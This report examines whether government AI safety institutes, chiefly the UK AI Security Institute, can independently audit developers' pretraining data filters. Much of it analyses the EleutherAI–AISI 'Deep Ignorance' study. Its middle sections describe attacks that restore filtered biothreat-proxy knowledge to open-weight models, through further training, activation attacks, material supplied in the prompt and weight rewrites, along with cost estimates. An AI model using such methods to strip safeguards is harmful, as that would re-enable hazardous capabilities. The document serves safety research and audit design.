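# Government AI safety institutes as research partners and possible auditors of training-data filtering

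## What an audit of a data filter would check, and what makes a tester independent

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States and several other countries have similar bodies. The institutes often do research with outside partners, and sometimes with the companies whose models they test.

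That research includes *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI on keeping hazardous text out of a model's training data. Some developers now say publicly that they filter their training data, and outsiders have almost no way to check. AISI has the expertise to check, but it also helped develop a leading version of the method. How much that should worry anyone depends on what checking a filter involves and what makes a checker independent.

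### Pretraining and filtering

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The developer assembles a huge body of text, called the corpus, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in it. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make its predictions slightly better. A corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents or more, and a few of them could help someone build a biological weapon.

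Developers can train a finished model to refuse questions about dangerous topics, but the knowledge usually stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can often bring it back with a little more training. In pretraining data filtering, the developer removes chosen documents from the corpus before training, so that the model never learns their content.

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so software sorts them. A filter might search for suspicious words and pass the matches to a classifier, a small model that scores how hazardous each document is. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter removes every document that scores above it.

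Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a filter removes 5,000 documents, 900 of them hazardous. The filter's recall, the share of all hazardous documents that it removes, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The model trains on the other 100 hazardous documents. The filter also removes 4,100 harmless documents, so its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous, is only 18%.

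Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and reduces precision. The pipeline in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) deliberately favors recall by scoring each text with two classifiers and using the more alarming score. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, on models of up to 521 million parameters (weights). Heavier filtering brought models closer, given enough scale, to the best attainable combination of little unwanted knowledge and much wanted knowledge, but it also made them worse at predicting the text they were supposed to keep. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to filter lightly, which is one reason to have an outsider check the filter.

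### The four claims

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own language model, has a short passage on safety filtering. Automated filters went through the corpus to detect, remove or redact content, including sexual material and unnecessary personal data. Detection "for individual harms" is to come later. The passage has no error rates. Suppose a developer wrote a paragraph like that about weapons-related biology. An auditor would have to take it apart into at least four claims:

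1. The definition of hazardous text is sound, meaning that it covers the text that would actually help someone do harm.
2. The filter finds the text that fits the definition.
3. The developer ran the filter on the corpus that the model really trained on.
4. The trained model lacks the knowledge.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a model might use permitted textbooks to reconstruct what the filter removed from the specialist literature.

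Filters differ widely in what they count as harmful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared filters that developers use against harmful language. One of them removed 45% of all sentences but left in 69.3% of those that other filters had classed as harmful. Deleting 45% of sentences at random would have left in about 55% of them, so by the other filters' standards this one did worse than chance. Its developers may have been targeting different text, and an auditor can't measure recall until someone defines what the filter should catch. For weapons-related text, writing that definition takes specialists, and some of their knowledge is secret. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because the work requires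 very sensitive knowledge. A government institute therefore has an advantage over any private auditor, at least in defining what the filter should catch.

An auditor can measure a filter's precision much more easily than its recall. To measure precision, the auditor reads a sample of the removed documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar check of a safety classifier that scores documents from 0 to 5, though the project used the scores to decide which texts should get an added reflection, not which to delete. Of 975 documents that the classifier had put in the most severe class, the check confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and public records of who owns a web address. Both samples in the check came from documents scoring 3 or higher, so it could not count the hazardous documents that the classifier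 had scored lower, which are needed to measure recall.

The invented corpus shows why people tend to skip that part. The filter kept 995,000 documents, and 100 of them are hazardous, about one in 9,950. An auditor who reads 1,000 kept documents at random will find no hazardous documents nine times out of ten. A clean sample of that size is also weak evidence, because at the usual 95% confidence it is compatible with as many as three misses per thousand. That would leave nearly 3,000 hazardous documents in the corpus, and recall would be about 23%. An auditor can do better by sampling just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, or by planting known hazardous documents and counting how many the filter catches. Both approaches require access to the filter and the corpus, and the second also requires a good set of test documents from someone other than the developer.

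An auditor would also need to check that the filtered corpus is the one used in training. A developer may have filtered an earlier copy, or added text afterwards. Training also tends to run in stages with separate data. O'Brien and colleagues used one corpus for the main run and a smaller one for a final phase, and had to filter both. An auditor would want the training logs and a cryptographic hash of the filtered corpus, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, to match against the data that the training run loaded, though this still assumes the developer has not falsified the logs.

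### What a test of the finished model can reach

A filter audit checks the developer's claim against the corpus, the filter and the training records. A model evaluation tests what the trained model can do, without inspecting how the developer made it. It can test only the last of the four claims, that the model lacks the knowledge, and is far better at refuting that claim than confirming it.

Testers can show that the claim is false by getting hazardous knowledge out of the model, but if they get nothing, the model may lack the knowledge or they may not have tried hard enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, that the worst behaviour found in an evaluation is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology likewise acknowledged in 2023 that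 evaluations may not fully reveal the limits of a model's capabilities.

Whether a model "lacks the knowledge" is also a matter of degree. A model may fail every direct question but recover the knowledge quickly under further training. In *DETER* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, a filtered model of about one billion parameters needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match the predictions of an unfiltered one. That figure may not hold for weapons knowledge in a larger model. Still, the result shows that a tester who can only question a model, and cannot train it further, can check only a small part of the claim that it lacks the knowledge.

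A low score also does not show that filtering produced it. The model may be too weak to know much about any subject, or later training may have taught it to refuse. A high score shows that something went wrong upstream, but not whether the definition of what to remove was bad, the classifier missed material it should have caught, or the filter never ran on the final corpus. A developer that wants to repair its filter, or a government deciding whether to rely on filtering as a safeguard, mainly needs to know what caused the score.

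Current arrangements fall well short of a filter audit. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, see training data. They define four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the first, and include samples of training data only from the second level up.

### Tester, research partner, auditor, regulator

Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, verification and auditing, terms that people use loosely. Evaluation measures or characterises the properties of a system or an organisation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For advanced AI, they also require that the auditor have deep, secure access to non-public information.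 By these definitions, pre-release testing is evaluation, and checking a filter is verification.

AISI was not meant to be an auditor in this sense. Its founding paper gave it three functions: evaluating AI systems, driving safety research, and exchanging information with other bodies on a voluntary basis. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI's tests therefore produce findings about what a model did under test, and the developer decides what to do about them.

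A research partnership leads to even fewer conclusions about the partner. The parties share an aim and jointly publish a method or a result, and nobody expects a verdict on either of them. An auditor gives an opinion that outsiders will rely on, so the auditor needs to see the records and has to answer for mistakes. A regulator has legal powers, which typically let it demand documents that a company would rather keep, and it can order changes or impose penalties when it finds a breach.

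AISI holds the first two roles, testing and research, but the line between them and auditing has been blurry from the start. The founding paper suggested research projects on techniques for analysing training data for bias, and on "assurance methods to verify compliance" with regulatory frameworks. So the institute might build tools for auditors without ever being one. Today the AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation inside a government department, and says that close collaboration with AI companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support their safety-related decisions. Ordinary outside evaluators have nothing comparable. A financial auditor who had helped a client's management with its decisions would face questions about their independence.

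### Independence, and two threats to it

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants divides independence into two parts in its code of ethics (IESBA, 2025). Independence of mind, also called independence in fact, means reaching a conclusion without being affected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the person's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

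The third party in that definition is an imaginary judge who knows and understands the relevant facts but need not be an accountant. Appearance is therefore a stricter test than public suspicion. An institute can pass even if newspapers criticize it, or fail even if nobody has noticed a problem. Appearance also matters separately from independence in fact, because outsiders cannot know what an auditor is thinking and can judge only from the circumstances.

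IESBA lists five kinds of threat to an accountant's judgement: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A threat is a condition that might distort judgement, so finding one does not prove bias. The accountant must assess how serious the threat is and, if it is too serious, remove its cause, apply safeguards or decline the work. A public institute that takes no fees from developers avoids the most common form of self-interest, the auditor's wish to keep a paying client. Two of the other threats apply directly to an institute that might audit filters.

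The code's self-review threat is the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, their own or a colleague's, on which the present judgement relies. An institute that had helped a developer build its filter and then audited that filter would clearly face this threat. AISI's position after *Deep Ignorance* is less clear. It co-designed a published method, which a developer might later adopt without its help. AISI would then be auditing someone else's filter after having concluded that filters of this design work. The code's wording covers this case to the extent that the audit relies on that conclusion, for instance by accepting the method's definition of hazardous text instead of testing it. An audit that checked only whether the developer had run the filter on the right corpus would hardly rely on it.

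Access dependence is an assessor's reliance on the goodwill of the party it assesses to be allowed to do the assessment. The accountants' list does not name it, perhaps because a company legally required to publish audited accounts cannot turn away every auditor. The closest item on that list is intimidation, in which actual or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively. Access dependence is widespread in AI. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators "depend on company goodwill", and they warn that even an auditor whose fee is safe may suspect that continued access depends on favourable findings. An assessor can feel this pressure without being threatened, because it knows the developer could refuse access next time.

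The paper favours private auditors under public oversight, and several of its co-authors have a stake in that view because they work for private organisations that already evaluate AI models. The paper's point about access applies to those organisations as much as to governments.

The two threats need different remedies. Giving the audit to people who had no part in the filtering research would reduce self-review, but the developer could still refuse them access. A legal right to inspect training data would end the dependence on the developer's goodwill, but the inspectors could still be auditing their own method.

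## The filtering study by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute

O'Brien and colleagues released their study in August 2025, revised it in February 2026 and published it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen users' questions and the model's answers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can omit this screening and train the model further on any text. The team reported that earlier safeguards built into the weights rarely withstood hostile training for more than a few dozen updates to the weights.

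The team aimed for tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a model can withstand before a removed or suppressed capability returns. They used biothreat proxy knowledge, harmless biology that stands in for weapons-relevant knowledge, so that they could publish most of their data and results.

### How the pipeline sorted documents

The team built a two-stage filter using papers from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of test questions that comes with collections of scientific papers. Its biology part has 24,453 papers that its makers labelled as containing proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

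The first stage is a keyword blocklist. The team had Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, search 15,231 of the proxy papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. The same model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Finally, the team dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Searching a document for these terms takes very little computing power. About 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the corpus.

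The strong filter deletes every document with two or more blocked terms. The weak filter sends these documents to a classifier, a version of the small language model ModernBERT-Large that the team trained to separate proxy documents from harmless ones. The classifier can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so the software splits longer documents into chunks and deletes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. To broaden the classifier's training data beyond papers, the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures and exams, where the same knowledge can appear, and added about 75,000 web documents that Llama had labelled.

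The models trained in two phases. The main phase used 500 billion tokens of English web text, about 410 million documents. A shorter final phase, called annealing, added 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific text. In the main phase, both filter variants used only the blocklist and removed 8.42% of the documents, roughly 34.5 million. They differed only in the annealing phase, where the strong filter removed 9.36% of documents and the weak filter removed 4.96%.

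Most of what the blocklist removed was probably harmless. Llama labelled 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, and put only about 11% of them in the proxy class. If that sample is typical, some 30 million of the 34.5 million deleted documents contained no proxy knowledge. O'Brien's team acknowledges that its filters probably have high false-positive rates. One of the removed documents it printed is a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic cut short. The University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, nevertheless described the pipeline as removing "only the relevant materials".

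Recall looks far better, as the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents in a labelled test set. But that set consisted largely of papers from the collection that supplied the blocked terms, and rewritten versions of those papers. The figure therefore measures how well the list works on documents like those its terms came from, not what it missed among the 375 million web documents it let through.

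Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building and running the filter added 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83%, when the classifier worked on both phases. The weak filter added 0.61%. About half of the larger figure went into generating synthetic text to train the classifier, which is done once and need not grow with the model. So a developer can't easily cite the extra computation as a reason not to filter.

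### The models and the corrected tests

The team trained all its models from scratch with the same architecture and settings, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models had smaller corpora, so they went through them slightly more than once to reach that total. Because only the training text differed, the team could isolate the effect of the filter, which would be impossible in a comparison between two companies' models.

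To measure proxy knowledge, the team used WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, each with four possible answers, so that guessing gives 25%. Much higher scores were possible without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46%, and three unrelated language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answers. The team removed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also made a cloze version with 1,076 questions, in which the model sees only the question and the software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

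These corrections made the team's own result look smaller. The strong filter lowered the score by about 13 points on the original questions and by about 8 on the corrected multiple-choice test. EleutherAI lists the scores in its documentation of the released models. The general-knowledge column is an average over four standard tests.

| Model | Multiple choice (corrected) | Cloze | General knowledge |
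|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| No filter, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 56.5% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models do about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they score 9 or 10 points above chance, about half the unfiltered model's margin. In their summary for EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues write that the best setups bring the score "to near-random chance", which is true only of the cloze test. The remaining margin could be real knowledge that the models pieced together from the biology left in their training data, or test-taking tricks that the corrections didn't remove.

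The team ruled out one alternative explanation for the drop, which was that filtering had removed so many exam-like texts that the models were bad at exams. When the team gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points and the gap between them remained.

Filtering barely reduced general knowledge. The weak filter's higher average score comes mostly from one reading-comprehension test, which is too little evidence to conclude that filtering improves a model.

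The extra-weak filter used the classifier in both phases with a much higher threshold, and removed only 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in annealing. It still achieved more than half of the strong filter's effect on the cloze test, as one would expect if most of the strong filter's deletions were false alarms. The share of documents removed is therefore a poor measure of how well a filter works, and a developer that announced it had deleted 8% of its corpus would have shown little about its filter's effectiveness.

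### Resistance to further training

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the finished models for two passes over WMDP's proxy papers, about 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps. They had surveyed earlier studies of such attacks on models with at least a billion parameters, and none reported more than 3,000 steps.

All the models improved on the test, but the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model at the end, which met the team's criterion for success. In the EleutherAI summary, the team distinguishes resistance from robustness. They did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but hoped it would hold off people who have little of it.

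The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when a hazardous topic comes up. Circuit breaking often beat filtering on plain questions, as the multiple-choice column of the table shows. But after a small amount of further training, the circuit-broken model's score rose back to the level of an unprotected model. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no biology papers, was enough to cause this. The same text did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is probably because circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights, where almost any disturbance can uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material.

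The one exception was attacks that interfere directly with a model's internal activations, without training it. These raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but failed on the cloze test, and the team suspects that the attacks had made the models better at handling the multiple-choice format.

The study's main finding is that filtering resisted more than ten times as much tampering as earlier methods. O'Brien's team acknowledges that 10,000 steps of tampering is still not a large amount, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. They hope the difficulty of getting data will limit tampering, because making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and text that is really dangerous may be harder to collect. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

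Stephen Casper of AISI, one of the two lead authors, went further in the University of Oxford announcement, saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The study doesn't support that, because the filtered models did acquire proxy knowledge under further training, though less of it. The difference between the paper and the quotation matters to someone who may later have to judge filters.

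### What filtering did not stop

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. A model with a search engine could therefore make up for much of its missing knowledge, although the person using it could also search directly.

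Circuit breaking blocked this route, so the team combined it with filtering. The combination resisted several attacks better than either method alone. However, no model withstood an attack that used both further training and the relevant text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the weakness can be useful when a company keeps a model's weights private. The company could filter the training data, then let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge.

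The models were also small and not very capable. They had no training in following instructions, and the unfiltered one scored 53% on the original biology questions, against 72% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size. A larger model might reconstruct more from permitted text. The tests measure recall of harmless facts, not the ability to make a weapon. O'Brien's team took WMDP's definition as given and did not try to define which real knowledge a developer ought to remove. The study therefore does not test whether the definition is sound, which is one of the four claims an auditor would have to check.

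The team also tried teaching models false information, thinking this might help more than leaving them ignorant, but the idea failed. They had a language model rewrite the proxy papers with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data. This slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test but tended to raise proxy scores on the other tests. The team guesses that the fake papers familiarised the models with biological language, which the models could then use to pick plausible answers.

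Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. The team tested a model from *Safety Pretraining*, whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. Retraining it to behave harmfully was only slightly harder than retraining its unfiltered counterpart, and getting it to do so with examples in the prompt was easier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory fact but can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost any text. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so this remains a hypothesis.

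### Who did the work, and with whose computers

The study was less of a government project than its author list suggests, though seven of the ten authors list AISI as an affiliation. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. Kyle O'Brien, also of EleutherAI, led the filtering and pretraining and worked out the corrected tests. Casper led the work on attacking the models and on circuit breaking and other baselines. O'Brien and Casper wrote much of the paper. Five others gave technical, logistical and writing support, and Biderman, Geoffrey Irving of AISI and Yarin Gal of Oxford and AISI advised.

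The filter came mainly from EleutherAI, and AISI's largest single contribution was trying to break it, which is close to its ordinary work as a tester. This division of work weakens the charge that AISI would be auditing its own invention, though seven people from the institute co-authored the paper, which concludes that the method works.

CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, donated the processors on which EleutherAI developed the filters. The pretraining runs took place under a $476,000 contract. According to the acknowledgements, another company, Prime Intellect, provided technical support during those runs, but they don't include the name of whoever paid for the runs. The attacks ran on Isambard, a British academic supercomputer. A fellowship in Cambridge partly supported O'Brien.

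EleutherAI has published 18 models, most of them with intermediate versions saved during training, so that others can follow how filtering changes a model as it learns. As a precaution, the team withheld the documents that the filter removed and redacted some of the prompts. Outsiders can therefore test the finished models thoroughly, but they can judge what the filter removed only from a handful of printed examples.

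None of this shows a tie between AISI and a company whose commercial models it tests. Neither the project summary by O'Brien and colleagues nor EleutherAI's documentation mentions an access agreement, a voluntary arrangement in which a developer lets an institute test its models. One may still exist, but AISI would hardly need it, because EleutherAI publishes its weights and anyone can test them. The study did give AISI a stake in the filtering method. If that stake distorts a later audit, it will be because AISI is reviewing its own work, not because it depends on a developer for access.

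### Later tests of the findings

Other researchers have since found the same general pattern in smaller models, filtering medical knowledge instead of biothreat proxies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. For the largest model, reaching a given level of medical ability took 7,000 times as much computing power after token filtering. Removing single tokens also did less harm to other abilities than removing whole documents, which suggests that O'Brien's team chose a relatively imprecise version of the method.

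At EPFL, the Swiss technical university, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi also found filtering harder to undo than suppression after training. In *DETER*, they trained a model on a filtered corpus and interleaved updates designed to make it worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the medical knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

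Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on enough medical text, whereas the filtered models from O'Brien's team did not fully recover after 305 million tokens. The two results are hard to compare because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien's team measured answers to exam questions. A model may pick up the style of a field long before it learns its facts. Any claim about tamper resistance therefore depends on what counts as recovery.

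AISI returned to filtering in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Seven of the twelve authors list AISI as an affiliation, and none of the twelve worked on the 2025 study. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. In the two largest models it also hurt predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size.

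However, the filtered models regained the lost performance when the team trained them on the removed sequences. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. The cost rose with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models, but Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself. They recommend also controlling access to the models or to the relevant data. They trained each model only once, and measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

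Maiwald's team also estimates that reversing the safeguard of the 2025 study would cost less than $100. They calculate about $50 for one training run, based on the processor time that O'Brien's team reported. This assumes that the filtered models fully recover after the 10,000 steps, but O'Brien's team reported that they were still behind at that point. Maiwald and colleagues note that the estimate also assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien's team expected to be scarce. A private individual could still afford the computing for a run several times as long.

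This later paper is some evidence of AISI's independence. Within 14 months of the original release, institute staff published findings that make filtering look less durable than their colleagues had suggested. An organisation anxious to protect its method could have left the work undone. But the findings didn't threaten any developer's product, so the paper shows nothing about how AISI would behave when a company that grants it access has relied on a filter.

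The sharpest criticism comes from an outside paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which questions whether the absence of knowledge explains the resistance at all. Its argument concerns recovery time, the number of training steps an attacker needs to bring a model's error below some threshold. A certificate of tamper resistance would guarantee a minimum recovery time. However, one can rewrite a model's weights so that every output stays the same. The rewritten model contains exactly as much information as before, but it may learn faster or slower because training acts on the weights, not the outputs. A guarantee based only on the information in the model must give both versions the same minimum, so that minimum can be no higher than the recovery time of the faster-learning version.

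They add an example small enough to check by hand. A model has a single weight *a* and predicts *aX*, where *X* is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is *X*. With *a* = 0 the model always predicts zero, so its output carries no information about the answer. Its error is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at zero is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1 and makes the model perfect, so its initial lack of information gave it only one step of resistance to training.

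Rosati and colleagues then tried this on the models EleutherAI had released. After 293 training steps on biology questions, the unfiltered model answered 68.9% of its training questions correctly and the strongly filtered model 58.5%. When they rewrote the filtered model's weights before training, it reached 69.3%. They could also rewrite the unfiltered model's weights so that it learned more slowly and looked more resistant than the filtered one.

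In their introduction, they call the original tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts" of how the weights happen to represent the model. Their data support a weaker claim. On questions that the models had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model reached 54.0%, above the original filtered model's 45.3% but below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. They made three runs of each, with results that varied by several points, and 293 steps is a small fraction of 10,000. They later limit the conclusion to these runs and write that filtering may still be useful. Even so, a tester who tries one attack on a model as released may measure an accident of its weights, so an auditor would also have to try rewritings that take little compute before crediting the filter.

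None of these groups retrained the original 6.9-billion-parameter models, so the central experiment still rests on one team's training runs. Other work does use the results, however. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, and includes a case study in which the strongly filtered model relearned the biology material. Removing the tokens that the software identified as important then increased the model's error about 21 times as much as removing random tokens did. A model that starts without this knowledge is convenient for such work because whatever it learns must have come from the new data.

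Another objection concerns who will use filtering, given that it works. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same techniques can remove historical events or political views. Keyword lists are enough to remove specific facts, and classifiers can increasingly identify abstract ideas. O'Brien's team designed its filter to remove only biology. But a government institute that helps develop such a method, and might later inspect its use, has a reason to check for wrongly removed text as well as text that the filter missed.

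### What developers disclose about their own filters

O'Brien's team found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what it filtered, how, how much it removed, or how it had checked the result. In the EleutherAI summary, O'Brien and colleagues say companies withhold these details because they guard their pretraining methods from competitors and fear copyright lawsuits over what is in the corpus. Both reasons would also make a company reluctant to show its corpus to an auditor.

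The remark still fits at least one developer in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions that the developer deleted duplicate text to limit memorisation, but it does not name the filtering software, give the share of documents removed or compare the model with an unfiltered one. It describes safety training after pretraining just as briefly, so readers cannot tell whether filtering or safety training was responsible for the model's behaviour. One report does not show what the whole industry discloses, and the largest developers may now disclose more about their 2026 models than they did about earlier ones.

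There are signs that more openness is possible. Maiwald and colleagues cite filtering research that Anthropic published in August 2025, shortly after O'Brien's team released its study. Such research can show that a company knows how to filter, but not what it did to the training data of a particular product. Developers of biological models have disclosed more. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, say they left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins and published measurements of how much worse the model became at predicting them.

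That is easier in biology, where public databases label most sequences by the organism they come from. A company filtering web text has no such labels, so its account of what it removed is only as accurate as its classifier. A language-model developer could still publish its definition, the share of documents removed at each stage, error rates on a labelled sample and a comparison with a small unfiltered model without releasing any hazardous documents, and O'Brien's team did nearly all of this.

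## How a shared method could distort a later audit

An error rate on a labelled sample is only as informative as the labels. O'Brien's team took most of its labels from the biology part of WMDP. Papers from that source supplied the terms for the blocklist, most of the classifier's examples of proxy text, and the text for the attempts to retrain the models. The team then used WMDP's questions to test whether the filtering had worked. An auditor who took test documents and questions from the same source would miss the same kinds of text as the filter, and could pass a filter that let dangerous material through.

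Shared materials can lead an honest, unbiased auditor to the same wrong verdict as an auditor that goes easy on its own work. Researchers have measured this kind of leniency in other fields.

### One collection with several uses

WMDP's makers wrote benchmark questions from some of the papers in their proxy collection but, as O'Brien and colleagues note, have not disclosed which question came from which paper. A filter built from the collection removes text that resembles the benchmark's sources, so one would expect the benchmark score to fall. A lower score shows that removing such text works, but it shows much less about hazardous knowledge that WMDP's makers left out. The 1,000 questions that O'Brien and colleagues added to test whether models could use information in a prompt came from summaries of papers in the same collection.

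O'Brien's team took the blocked terms from one group of papers and tested the blocklist on another, and it kept each rewritten paper in the same group as its original. The filter therefore could not score well just because the team had used the test documents to build it. But both groups reflect the same choice of subjects and, as the team acknowledges, consist almost entirely of scientific writing.

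The recall figures show how easily a test can become circular. The team measured the blocklist's recall at 98.02% on WMDP papers and their rewritten versions, and at 98.21% after adding 1,027 web documents that Llama had labelled as proxy text. Llama had labelled only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of them, and adding them raised the figure without testing recall on web text. Working backwards from the percentages gives about 194 misses in both cases, among 9,782 documents without the web text and 10,809 with it.

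Researchers commonly reuse these materials. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used WMDP's biology text to remove knowledge from a model, then used samples of the same text to test whether the knowledge came back. The case study in *Bergson* retrained the strongly filtered model on a mixture that was 85% WMDP text and scored it on the corrected questions from O'Brien's team. Shared materials make results comparable, and none of these researchers was auditing a company. But a private auditor with no link to AISI who downloaded the same files would have the same blind spots. Moving the audit to another organisation therefore helps only if that organisation uses its own test materials.

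Benchmark contamination is a related problem. If test questions leak into a model's training text, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a check that did not rely on the procedures of the people who assembled the training text. The researchers searched up to a million documents from each of four corpora for 13-word sequences that also occurred in 303,139 test items. For nine of the twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in any sample. They then removed the overlap from the training text and, separately, from the tests.

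An auditor could use the same search to compare the test documents with the papers behind a filter. The search would find copied passages but miss separate papers on the same narrow subject, and for a filter, shared subjects matter more than shared wording.

### How large the error could be

In an invented example, a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones. Of these, 800 are research papers like those in the shared labels, and 200 are informal notes on technique that use few scientific terms. The filter catches 760 of the papers (95%) and 40 of the notes (20%). It removes 800 of the 1,000 hazardous documents, so its true recall is 80%.

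An auditor who draws test documents from the shared collection tests the filter only on papers and reports that it catches 95% of hazardous documents. That figure implies that about 50 hazardous documents remain in the corpus, but 200 remain (40 papers and 160 notes). A larger sample from the same collection would make the 95% estimate more precise but would still contain no notes.

The auditor could instead read what the filter kept. Suppose it kept 900,000 documents, of which 200, or 1 in 4,500, are hazardous. The chance that *n* randomly drawn documents are all harmless is (4,499/4,500)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 13,500 documents. The auditor would therefore have to read about that many to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one hazardous document.

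Reading the sample at a minute per document would take a specialist 225 hours. The sample would contain about three hazardous documents on average, enough to show that the filter misses some but too few to estimate how many. To estimate that number to within about 20% with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 documents, a third of those the filter kept.

A second detector can reduce how much text auditors have to read. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of four published filters for hateful, toxic or sexual text, ran separate safety classifiers on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. The sentences all came from documents in which at least one filter had flagged something else, so the audit could not show what the filters missed in documents that all four had passed.

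In the invented corpus, suppose the second detector finds 60% of the hazardous papers (480) and 60% of the hazardous notes (120), and specialists confirm all 600. The filter had caught 95% of those papers (456) and 20% of those notes (24), for a total of 480 documents. The auditor therefore estimates the filter's recall at 480/600, or 80%, which is correct.

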